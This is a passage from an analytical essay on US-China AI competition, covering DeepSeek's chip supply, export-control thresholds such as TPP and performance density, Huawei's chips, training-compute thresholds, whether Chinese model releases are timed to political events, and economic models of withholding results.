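The dispute about DeepSeek's chips is partly about American law, which allowed the H800 to be sold to China until October 2023 but never allowed sales of the more capable H100. DeepSeek said it used H800s, but it would have said so in either case, because admitting to training on H100s in its own data centre would have meant admitting to a breach of that law.

V3's design is better evidence. H800s exchange data more slowly than H100s do, and DeepSeek put much engineering work into keeping its chips calculating while data moved between them. Allen credits the industry analyst Ben Thompson with pointing out that many of these techniques make most sense on chips with limited connections. A laboratory with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this work. The design strongly suggests that DeepSeek had many H800s and that they were enough to train V3, but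 it doesn't rule out that the company had other chips elsewhere.

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the trading firm High-Flyer, had far more than the 2,048 chips in the report. Allen relayed its estimate of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, including at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

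That is nearly 300 times the $5.576 million figure, but the two amounts do not contradict each other. The smaller is the notional rent for a single training run, and the larger is the price of equipment that the companies could use for years and for many purposes, including trading. The companies could have owned 50,000 chips and used 2,048 of them for V3.

The allegation about 10,000 H100s is the serious one, because H20s and H800s were legal to buy for part of the period. Chinese news reports also said that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but his industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, who showed them evidence of completed deals. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek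 of spying* noted in April 2025 that a House committee had accused DeepSeek of violating the export controls.

DeepSeek said in its Nature article that it had used A100s in preparatory experiments. Chinese firms could buy A100s legally before October 2022, so this reveals little about whether DeepSeek acquired chips unlawfully. The evidence that it obtained H100s unlawfully still consists mainly of anonymous sources and allegations, although the smuggling networks make it credible that it could have done so.

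There is less reason to think that DeepSeek lowered its figures to discredit the controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A company trying to persuade Washington that its controls were futile would hardly have called them a problem.

### The A800 and H800

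The H800 existed only because of how the United States had written its first chip rule. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip if it crossed two limits at once: a processing performance of 4,800, in the unit now called total processing performance (TPP), and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must constantly share results.

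A chip that stayed below either limit was legal. Nvidia kept the A100's processing power but reduced its interconnect speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from the H100 in a similar way.

Government sources told Allen that American officials knew the rule would block the A100 and H100, and had assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. The officials expected a new design for China to take the usual several years. But Nvidia builds spare capacity and fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts and still sell the rest. It could therefore slow the connections of a finished A100 just by blowing some of its fuses.

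Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The replacement rule came out in October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the intervening year, but that total includes other products, and the company did not publish separate figures for the two chips.

Nvidia broke no law, but the A800 is an unusually clear example of gaming a capability indicator, because the company changed the one number that determined legality and left most of the chip's usefulness for AI intact. DeepSeek's engineers did have to work around the slower connections, and a less skilled laboratory might have got much less out of the same chips.

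### The formulas of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that certain chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped interconnect speed and defined two measures:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. An exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

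The die area is the surface of the chip's modern logic circuits in square millimetres, excluding separate stacks of memory. These were the limits for chips meant for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice for exports to China |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice for exports to China |
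| All other combinations | | No licence under this rule |

The bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that only lowering the TPP limit would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, which officials did not want to control. Under the density rule, an older chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and needs no licence, while a newer chip with the same TPP and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence.

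The A800 kept the A100's TPP of 4,992, so it now needed a licence, as did the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which by its published specifications performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points under the limit of 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. Two such narrow margins are hard to explain unless Nvidia designed the chip to fit the rule.

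This time Nvidia had to give up far more, since the H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, and in that respect the new measure worked. But neither formula included memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users. The H20's bandwidth was about 4,000 gigabytes a second, higher than the H100's. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for the H200 set limits on both memory bandwidth and TPP.

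TPP also depends on information from the companies that the 2023 rule restricts. The rule uses the highest speed that a chip's maker claims in published material. A maker that wants customers will usually advertise a high speed, so this is a reasonable safeguard for products on open sale.

It is weaker for a Chinese firm that sends a design to a foreign factory. According to CSET, factories could not screen incoming designs for TPP or density and relied mainly on what their customers told them. The bureau therefore also required factories to investigate further when a design had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, because a customer that could easily misstate a chip's speed would struggle to hide billions of transistors from its manufacturer.

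The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC nevertheless made what Allen called a "strategically significant quantity" of chips for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies. The American government tightened its rules for chip factories again in January 2025.

### Huawei's chips in the decisions on the H20 and H200

Huawei's performance, by contrast, became an argument for letting Nvidia sell to China. In July 2025 the administration agreed to license the H20 again, and Sacks argued that the United States should not leave the whole Chinese market to Huawei. The decision on the H200 that December reportedly followed a review of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which seemed comparable to Nvidia's systems.

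Whether it was comparable depends on the unit of comparison. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which was on sale at the same time, using the companies' published peak speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations a second.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed of each chip | about 780 | about 2,500 |
| Speed of the whole system | about 300,000 | about 180,000 |

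Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast, but each of its chips is less than a third as fast, and the system uses roughly four times as much electricity. An official who called the systems comparable and a critic who said Huawei's chips were far behind could therefore both be telling the truth. A Chinese buyer with cheap power might not care about the difference, as long as Huawei could deliver enough chips.

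The officials' view looks weakest on supply. Allen reported in April 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, expected to process 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre production lines by the end of the year. If SMIC had used all of them for Huawei's AI chips, it could have made millions of Ascend 910Cs a year. Allen thought this unlikely, because Huawei also needed the lines for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC had other customers. Officials reportedly expected a few million chips in 2026, which is close to this upper limit.

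Even with a large number of chips, Huawei would not have matched Nvidia. McGuire estimated Huawei's total computing power at about 4 percent of Nvidia's. A count of chips also overstates what Chinese developers can do with them. Allen noted that buyers were leaving much of their Ascend capacity idle because little AI software was compatible with it. He expected a developer like DeepSeek to need several years to move all its work from Nvidia's software to Huawei's.

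Allen expected Huawei to expand production dramatically, and he considered a Chinese supply of AI chips a greater challenge than DeepSeek. So the officials had reason to take Huawei seriously as a future competitor, but the independent estimates give much less support to the claim that it was already a substitute for Nvidia across the Chinese market.

### Thresholds for training compute

Lawmakers have also used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's advanced AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models above 10^26. These thresholds are convenient because developers can calculate before training whether a model will exceed them, and nobody has to agree on how to test the finished model.

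Training compute is also a poor guide to capability when training methods are improving. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. Both statements appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post mostly about other ways of tracking progress.

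Anthropic could have stayed under the California threshold without trying to evade it. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in the first year would take 10^26 in the second and about 3 × 10^25 in the third. By then it would use less compute than most people expect and fall below the threshold, even if its developer paid no attention to the law.

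Deliberate avoidance would probably leave models just below the limit, as with the H20. Kaplan's post suggests otherwise, since he wrote that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong). Outsiders cannot check for the pattern because Anthropic has not published figures for each model.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended since June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25 FLOPs. He expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. A firm using the threshold to escape regulation would have little reason to propose lowering it.

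McCandlish's explanation also makes Anthropic look efficient, as the claimed training cost of $5.576 million did for DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed McCandlish's figures. But the admission is easier to believe because it is awkward for a developer that campaigns for chip controls. It implies that a rival could do more with limited hardware than many people had thought.

The statement covers most of the year's models, so some of the largest could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Claude Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have exceeded 10^26. McCandlish clarified that the total includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out that stage.

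A company whose training runs are small can still have a large computing budget, because research experiments and serving customers also take computing power. A threshold for single training runs does not count these uses. At V3's cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The run would account for about 2 percent of that.

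backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more models within reach of such an agreement. It would still have missed DeepSeek V3, which at an estimated 2.9 × 10^24 operations used less than a third of that amount.

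## Release dates and political events

A company that publishes an accurate score still chooses when to publish it. When a strong Chinese model comes out close to a summit or an inauguration, some commentators conclude that Beijing chose the date.

The table lists four Chinese launches and several American acts that came close to political events.

| Date | Act | Nearby event | Other possible explanation |
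|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2023 | Huawei starts selling the Mate 60 Pro | US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is in China | Competition with Apple |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump's inauguration, the same day | Lunar New Year, nine days later |
| 23 April 2026 | White House accuses Chinese actors of large-scale distillation | Beijing summit, 21 days later | A House committee had advanced a bill on the subject the day before |
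| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 | The accusation, a day earlier, and the Beijing summit, 20 days later | The model was already weeks late |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of V4 | Beijing summit, 13 days later | V4 was a week old |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic publishes its paper calling for tighter controls | First day of the Beijing summit | The summit made the subject topical |
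| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Shanghai AI conference, which opens the next day | The conference is also a trade show |
| Mid-November 2026 | US restricts remote use of American chips | Shenzhen summit on 19 November | A loophole in existing rules |

### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone became an indicator of Chinese chipmaking because it contained a 7-nanometre chip, the most advanced China had produced. Huawei began selling it without notice while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the export controls, was visiting China. *Netizens excited over Huawei’s latest Mate60 series* (2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted internet users who called the phone the "best souvenir" for her. Some recalled that China had first flown its J-20 fighter during a visit by the US defence secretary in 2011.

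Industry observers told the newspaper that Huawei had originally planned the launch for mid-to-late September. Huawei probably had a reason for bringing it forward, so the change is better evidence of deliberate timing than the coincidence alone. But the same observers suggested that the reason was commercial, because Apple was expected to launch its new iPhone on 12 September. Huawei's explanation, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *The Gong Launched by Huawei*, was that 29 August marked the shipment of its 100 millionth Mate phone. The company said it could not have announced the launch earlier because it did not know when it would reach that total.

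ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agreed with the China analyst Bill Bishop that the launch was an "orchestrated snub". It reasoned that state media would not have celebrated the phone so loudly if Beijing had disapproved. The coverage is good evidence that Beijing was pleased afterwards, but not that officials chose the date.

The launch was also risky for China. ChinaTalk noted that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, had kept quiet about its first 7-nanometre chips, and that reporting on them in mid-2022 had helped bring about that October's export controls. American politicians soon cited the Mate 60 in demanding tighter controls. According to Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*, Raimondo told Congress she was "upset" by the news but said there was no evidence Huawei could make such chips in large numbers. Huawei may have had a domestic audience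 in mind, since both it and SMIC wanted Chinese leaders to keep funding advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk.

Huawei later scheduled its formal launch event for 25 September. Che noted in *Tech war* that Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, had come home on the same date two years earlier, after her house arrest in Canada. So many dates are meaningful that an observer can link almost any launch to one.

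### DeepSeek R1

Allen, the CSIS analyst, saw the same pattern in the release of DeepSeek's R1. *What's behind the DeepSeek freakout?* (2025) quotes him as saying that "the technology is legitimate and impressive, but the timing is politically motivated". He thought the aim was to change the political narrative under a new administration. This motive was plausible because Trump had told agencies to review the export controls that DeepSeek's chief executive complained about and report by 1 April.

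The main rival explanation is Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January. The Independent cited local reports that DeepSeek's offices were deserted from the 28th, so the company had a practical reason to finish before then. *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) listed releases by three other Chinese firms, MiniMax, Tencent and Alibaba, in the weeks before the holiday.

Chinese developers rushed to release models before the holiday again in 2026, when there was no inauguration. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 both came out on 12 February, three days before the break began. This supports the holiday explanation, but the evidence is weaker because the 2026 rush was partly a result of R1's success. The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* reported that many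 of these firms wanted to steal attention from DeepSeek or avoid being caught off guard again.

R1 also seems to have come out roughly when it was ready. When DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of the model on 20 November, it said open-source models were "coming soon". It finished V3, the model R1 is built on, in late December. That left 18 weekdays between New Year's Day and the closure of its offices. If DeepSeek had picked one at random, it would have had a 1 in 18 chance of choosing inauguration day and a 5 in 18 chance of choosing a day that week. The match to the exact day is therefore some evidence for Allen's view, though the match to the week is not very surprising.

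Inauguration day was also a poor choice for anyone seeking attention in Washington. Verdict described the release as quiet at first and said the news took a few days to sink in. Nvidia's shares did not plunge until a week later.

Competition explains some of the other launches better than it explains R1's. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-Max on the first day of the holiday, and To Vima reported speculation that the company felt pressure from DeepSeek or wanted to launch when people had free time.

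Some analysts went further than Allen and suggested that the Chinese government had coordinated the launches. Lim quoted a description of them as "coordinated psyops" against recent American announcements, chiefly Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. But Trump announced Stargate on 21 January, the day after R1 came out and about a week after MiniMax's release, so neither release could have been a response to it. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan called the launches "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government" but gave no evidence beyond their closeness in time.

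Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among those advising Premier Li Qiang on a draft of the government's annual work report. Li held a meeting to hear advice on the draft on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and the guests also included people from health, culture and sport. The invitation shows official interest in DeepSeek but has no obvious connection with the launch date.

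Other accounts make close government direction seem less likely. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, described DeepSeek as an outlier without strong government links. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success. Leaders could have approved a release date without expecting the reaction that followed, but their apparent surprise makes a carefully planned demonstration less plausible.

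### DeepSeek V4

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). DeepSeek released a preview of V4 the next day. Muller (2026) reported in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* that Beijing called the allegations "baseless".

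News of the accusation had appeared by 11:33 a.m. in Washington (11:33 p.m. in Beijing), the timestamp on the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). DeepSeek could have decided overnight to release a finished model in response, but that was too little time to build one.

The White House could also have timed Kratsios's memo to precede V4. The model was widely expected, and Kratsios argued in the memo that distilled models only appear to match American ones, which would have been a useful message to publish just before an impressive Chinese launch. There is no evidence that officials knew V4's release date, so this is as speculative as the claim that DeepSeek released V4 in response to the memo.

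V4's repeated delays make it harder to believe that DeepSeek timed the release precisely to political events. In January, The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026) reported that a major DeepSeek release was expected around Lunar New Year. TechNode, citing the Financial Times, then reported that V4 was expected in the first week of March. On 4 March, Thorbecke was still asking where V4 was in *Silicon Valley’s Uproar Elevates DeepSeek* (2026).

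Trump's Beijing summit was also postponed. He was originally due there from 31 March to 2 April, and on 25 March he announced new dates of 14 and 15 May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump to visit China in May after Iran war postponed trip* (2026). Beijing had never publicly confirmed the original dates, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The postponement cannot explain the first part of V4's delay, because V4 had already missed its expected early March release by the time Trump publicly raised the possibility of a delay, around 16 March. It could have influenced the rest, with DeepSeek moving the release to match the new summit dates. V4 would have come out about four weeks before the original summit and actually came out about three weeks before the new one.

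The delay of DeepSeek's V4 model may have had a technical cause. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) relayed a claim by a social media account linked to Chinese state television that DeepSeek had spent months adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The account had an interest in praising Chinese chips, but Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) had reported a similar delay, in which DeepSeek postponed an earlier model after failing to train it on Huawei's hardware.

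DeepSeek also had to consider rivals such as Moonshot, which had released Kimi K2.6 only days earlier, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). If someone did time V4 for the summit, it had little visible effect on the official record. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*.

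### Kimi K3

Moonshot seems to have chosen Kimi K3's release date deliberately. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) and Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026) both date the release to 16 July, the day before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai. A photograph published by Fortune (2026) shows Xi Jinping at the opening.

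But companies go to such conferences to launch products. Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*, reported that more than 260 large AI models were making their debut there and that 1,100 companies were exhibiting. With so many debuts, the organisers could expect a few strong models even if no official chose the release dates. ChinaTechNews' *What Does the Latest Development from China's Moonshot AI Mean for Competitors?* (2026) reported that industry trackers had expected a somewhat smaller Kimi model in the third quarter.

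Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July but promised the downloadable weights only for 27 July. It may have rushed the 16 July launch to be in time for the conference. For the first eleven days, when K3's results got the most attention, outsiders could test it only through Moonshot's own service. Moonshot would have benefited from this whether it was trying to impress customers, investors or the president.

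A month before K3's release, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). The withdrawal might have made a Chinese alternative more attractive, but Moonshot could hardly have planned a model of K3's size in a month.

### American announcements before the Beijing summit

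Axios remarked that the distillation accusation could complicate Trump's visit to Beijing. If the White House wanted leverage for the talks, three weeks beforehand was a reasonable time to make the accusation. Events in Congress offer a more ordinary explanation for the timing. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would authorise sanctions for distillation, and Kratsios's memo came out the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been complaining publicly about the practice for months.

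CAISI's report of 1 May, which rated V4 behind the leading American models, gave American negotiators a convenient figure two weeks before the summit. But an evaluator that tests important models as they appear would probably have published at about the same time. A better test of motive would compare how long CAISI took to evaluate V4 with how long it takes to evaluate models released when no summit is near.

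Anthropic's paper, published on the first day of the summit, is easier to interpret. The company wanted to influence American policy towards China and published when people were paying attention to that policy. Lobbying groups routinely time their publications this way, and doing so requires no government involvement.

### How many coincidences to expect

Commentators remember the launches that fell near political events and tend to forget the others. A base-rate test corrects for this by estimating how many launches would have fallen near an event if their dates were random.

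Suppose six political events take place in a year, and a release counts as near one if it comes on the same day or within seven days either side. Each window lasts 15 days. If the windows do not overlap, they cover 90 days, or about 25 percent of the year. Of eight releases with random dates, about two should fall near an event. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 90/365)^8 = 0.90.

| Releases near an event, out of eight | Chance of at least this many |
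|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

One or two striking coincidences a year are therefore normal. At the usual 5 percent significance level, at least five of the eight releases would have to fall near an event for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Eight Chinese releases between January and October 2026 can serve as a trial, though the list is far from complete. They are GLM-5 and M2.5 on 12 February, Kimi K2.6 around 20 April, V4 on 24 April, K3 on 16 July, two updates to V4 around 31 July and 12 August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (Willison, 2026) covers the V4 updates, and *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (China Daily, 2026) covers the last release.

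Four events in those ten months were scheduled in advance: the original summit date of 31 March, the Beijing summit, the Shanghai conference and the Washington summit in September. Their windows cover 60 of the 304 days, so on average 1.6 of the eight releases would fall near an event by chance, but only K3 does.

If the analyst also counts the American distillation accusations of April and September, V4 and Kimi K2.6 qualify too, bringing the total to three. The chance of three or more is between 31 and 44 percent, depending on how much the two September windows overlap, so that total is still unremarkable. K2.6 came out before the April accusation, so it could not have been a response to it.

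Analysts who choose political events after seeing the release dates can easily find coincidences. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025) reported the launch of DeepSeek V3.2 on 1 December 2025, a week before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The reported reason for Trump's decision was Huawei's hardware, although the timing could suggest a link to DeepSeek's release.

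Widening the window has a similar effect. V4 came out 20 days before the Beijing summit, so calling it "near" the summit requires a window of at least 20 days on either side. Six of these 41-day windows would cover two thirds of the year, so most releases would fall near an event.

A match to the exact day is more informative. With six one-day events, the chance that at least one of eight random releases falls on the same day as an event is only 12 percent. But Chinese developers release far more than eight models a year, and with 30 releases the chance rises to 39 percent.

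The test also assumes that release dates are independent, but developers launch before the same holidays and respond to one another. If three rivals release models in the same week, a single event can produce three matches. This dependence makes high counts more common than the table suggests.

A low count also does not rule out deliberate timing. If officials had timed two of the eight releases and the other six were random, the count would reach five only 16 percent of the time. The test can show that a few coincidences are weak evidence, but it would usually miss a government that timed only its most important launches.

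### Evidence of intent

The best evidence of political timing would be a document or message showing that someone chose a release date because of a political event. Testimony about an official instruction would be nearly as good. A finished model that went unreleased until a summit would also suggest political timing, if the developer had no technical or commercial reason to wait.

V4 comes closest to that last description. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, a Reuters report from late February, indicates that some version of the model existed about two months before its release. But a version that chipmakers can use to prepare their hardware may still need a lot of work, and adapting it to Huawei's chips would account for much of the wait.

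Chinese officials have given DeepSeek instructions on other matters. Dawn cited a person familiar with Chinese official thinking as saying that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. Semafor reported that officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's technology, which indirectly delayed a model. The government clearly has ways to influence DeepSeek, and moving a launch by a few days would be much less demanding than changing chips. But neither report is about an instruction on a release date, and the published arguments that Beijing timed the Mate 60 and R1 releases are inferences from the dates and from who benefited.

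The strongest evidence that officials time their actions around a summit comes from the United States and concerns policy measures rather than model releases. The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the export-control office had been told to avoid tough moves on China, partly to help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

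Reuters then published its own account in February 2026, which The Standard carried as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Its sources said the administration had shelved several measures ahead of the planned summit, including a ban on China Telecom's US operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres. After Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in October 2025, managers had told staff in the office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The sources were anonymous, but several people described the decisions, and the account includes that specific instruction to staff. The Commerce Department said it was still actively using its powers.

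The restraint was not total. The administration made the distillation accusation three weeks before one summit and restricted remote access to chips within days of another. Still, if Washington issues no new controls before a summit, the reason may be the meeting itself, so the lack of action is poor evidence that officials think the gap with China is comfortable.

The American government has also intervened directly in the release of models, as with Fable and Mythos. It asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model, according to a headline in The Information. The stated reason in both cases was security, so they are evidence that a government can control release dates, but not that it used them for diplomacy.

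## Withholding and delaying results

Developers and governments keep some results private, and outsiders then have to decide what the silence means. Economists studying companies and their investors worked out one answer in the early 1980s.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a company gains nothing by hiding a poor result if disclosure is free, the audience can verify the result, and everyone knows that the company has one. The company with the best result publishes it. The audience then assumes that the silent companies have worse results, so the company with the second-best result publishes too, and so on until nearly all have disclosed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

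Suppose three laboratories have privately tested their models, which scored 90, 50 and 40. An official knows the three scores but not which laboratory got each one. The official gives every silent laboratory the average score of those expected to stay silent, and each laboratory wants the highest assessment it can get. If all three stay silent, the official assesses each at 60, so the laboratory with 90 publishes. The other two now average 45, so the laboratory with 50 publishes as well. The official then assesses the last laboratory at 40 whether or not it publishes.

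Changing one assumption at a time stops the unravelling at different points.

| Assumption | Who publishes | Assessment of a silent laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | 90 and 50 (40 is indifferent) | 40 |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 20 points | 90 only | 45 |
| A rival responds to a score above 80, costing the laboratory 60 points | Nobody | 60 |
| Half of all laboratories have no result | 90 only | 54 |

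Robert Verrecchia studied the effect of disclosure costs in 1983. If publishing costs 20, the best laboratory still gains by doing it, since it ends up with 70. The laboratory with 50 would end up with 30, less than the 40 it would get if it withheld its result and the official assumed the worst. For an AI developer, disclosure costs might include staff time, outside checks, or revealing how it achieved the result.

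Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Ding (2026) summarises in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, adds a competitor who also hears the news. In the example, if the laboratory with 90 published, it would provoke its rival and end up with 30. It does better by staying silent along with the weaker laboratories, which are willing to be mistaken for it.

The last row is based on Ronald Dye's 1985 work on audiences that are unsure whether there is anything to disclose. In an example with six laboratories, three have no result and an average ability of 60, one has a result of 90 and publishes it, and the other two have results of 50 and 40. The five silent laboratories average 54, so the one with 50 is better off staying silent. In this example, it stays silent whenever more than a quarter of laboratories have no result.

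If expense is the only reason not to publish, a laboratory's silence is a sign of weakness. But if rivals could learn from its results, the strongest laboratory may be the one that stays silent. AI developers have reason to worry about rivals, and outsiders seldom know whether a laboratory has finished a better model, so analysts should not assume that a quiet laboratory has fallen behind.

Silence can also be the safest choice when a developer does not know what its audience wants, as the title of a CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests. The same strong result might persuade one official to buy a model and another to restrict it.

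In the model in *Not Only What But also When*, investors interpret later disclosures more favourably, but managers who care about the short-term share price, for example before selling new shares, are more likely to disclose early. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That gave them a reason to show strong results quickly, so a delay was probably costly, which is some evidence that they meant what they said about safety. However, a reputation for caution might also appeal to investors.

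### Concealing and revealing military capabilities

Governments face a similar choice with weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) distinguished ordinary military secrets from "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an adversary learns of them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a cyber weapon that exploits a software flaw may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw. However, a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, and an adversary may dismiss an unproven claim to have one.

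In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) concentrated on long peacetime competitions. They found that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and if the adversary would struggle to respond.

| | Adversary can respond easily | Adversary would respond slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Only capability of its kind | Conceal | Depends on the case |
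| One of several | Depends on the case | Reveal |

American tracking of Soviet submarines moved between these categories during the Cold War. In a 2021 podcast from the journal International Security, Long explained that in the 1960s the United States had few other sources of equally good warning of a major Soviet attack, and expected the Soviets to find countermeasures easily. It kept its tracking secret until a spy ring exposed it. By the 1980s, American officials believed the Soviets would find it very hard to build quiet submarines, and admirals discussed the capability in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker said the aim was to show Moscow a "mountain" of industrial strength too high to climb.

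In Long's view, revealing a capability is less useful in a crisis than in a prolonged competition. In a crisis, the adversary could back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. A state that reveals a capability during a prolonged competition has a better chance of a lasting gain, such as persuading the other side to abandon a programme. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may reveal a system to make competitors spend money on countermeasures, perhaps against a threat they only partly understand.

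States usually have options between total secrecy and full disclosure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, pointed out that a state can show what a weapon does and hide how it works. He also repeated the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles on deck, while the American ships kept better weapons out of sight. Similarly, in AI rankings, a country whose developers release everything may look stronger than one whose developers hold back their best models.

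Green and Long's reasoning fits some AI results better than others. If a model finds flaws in an adversary's software, publishing the list lets the adversary fix them, while publishing only the model's score on a security test reveals much less. A model's ability in mathematics or programming is not lost when others learn of it. The danger is that others will imitate it, which is closer to the concern about technological diffusion that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised in *Correspondence*, their exchange with Green and Long.

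### How knowledge of the gap affects a race

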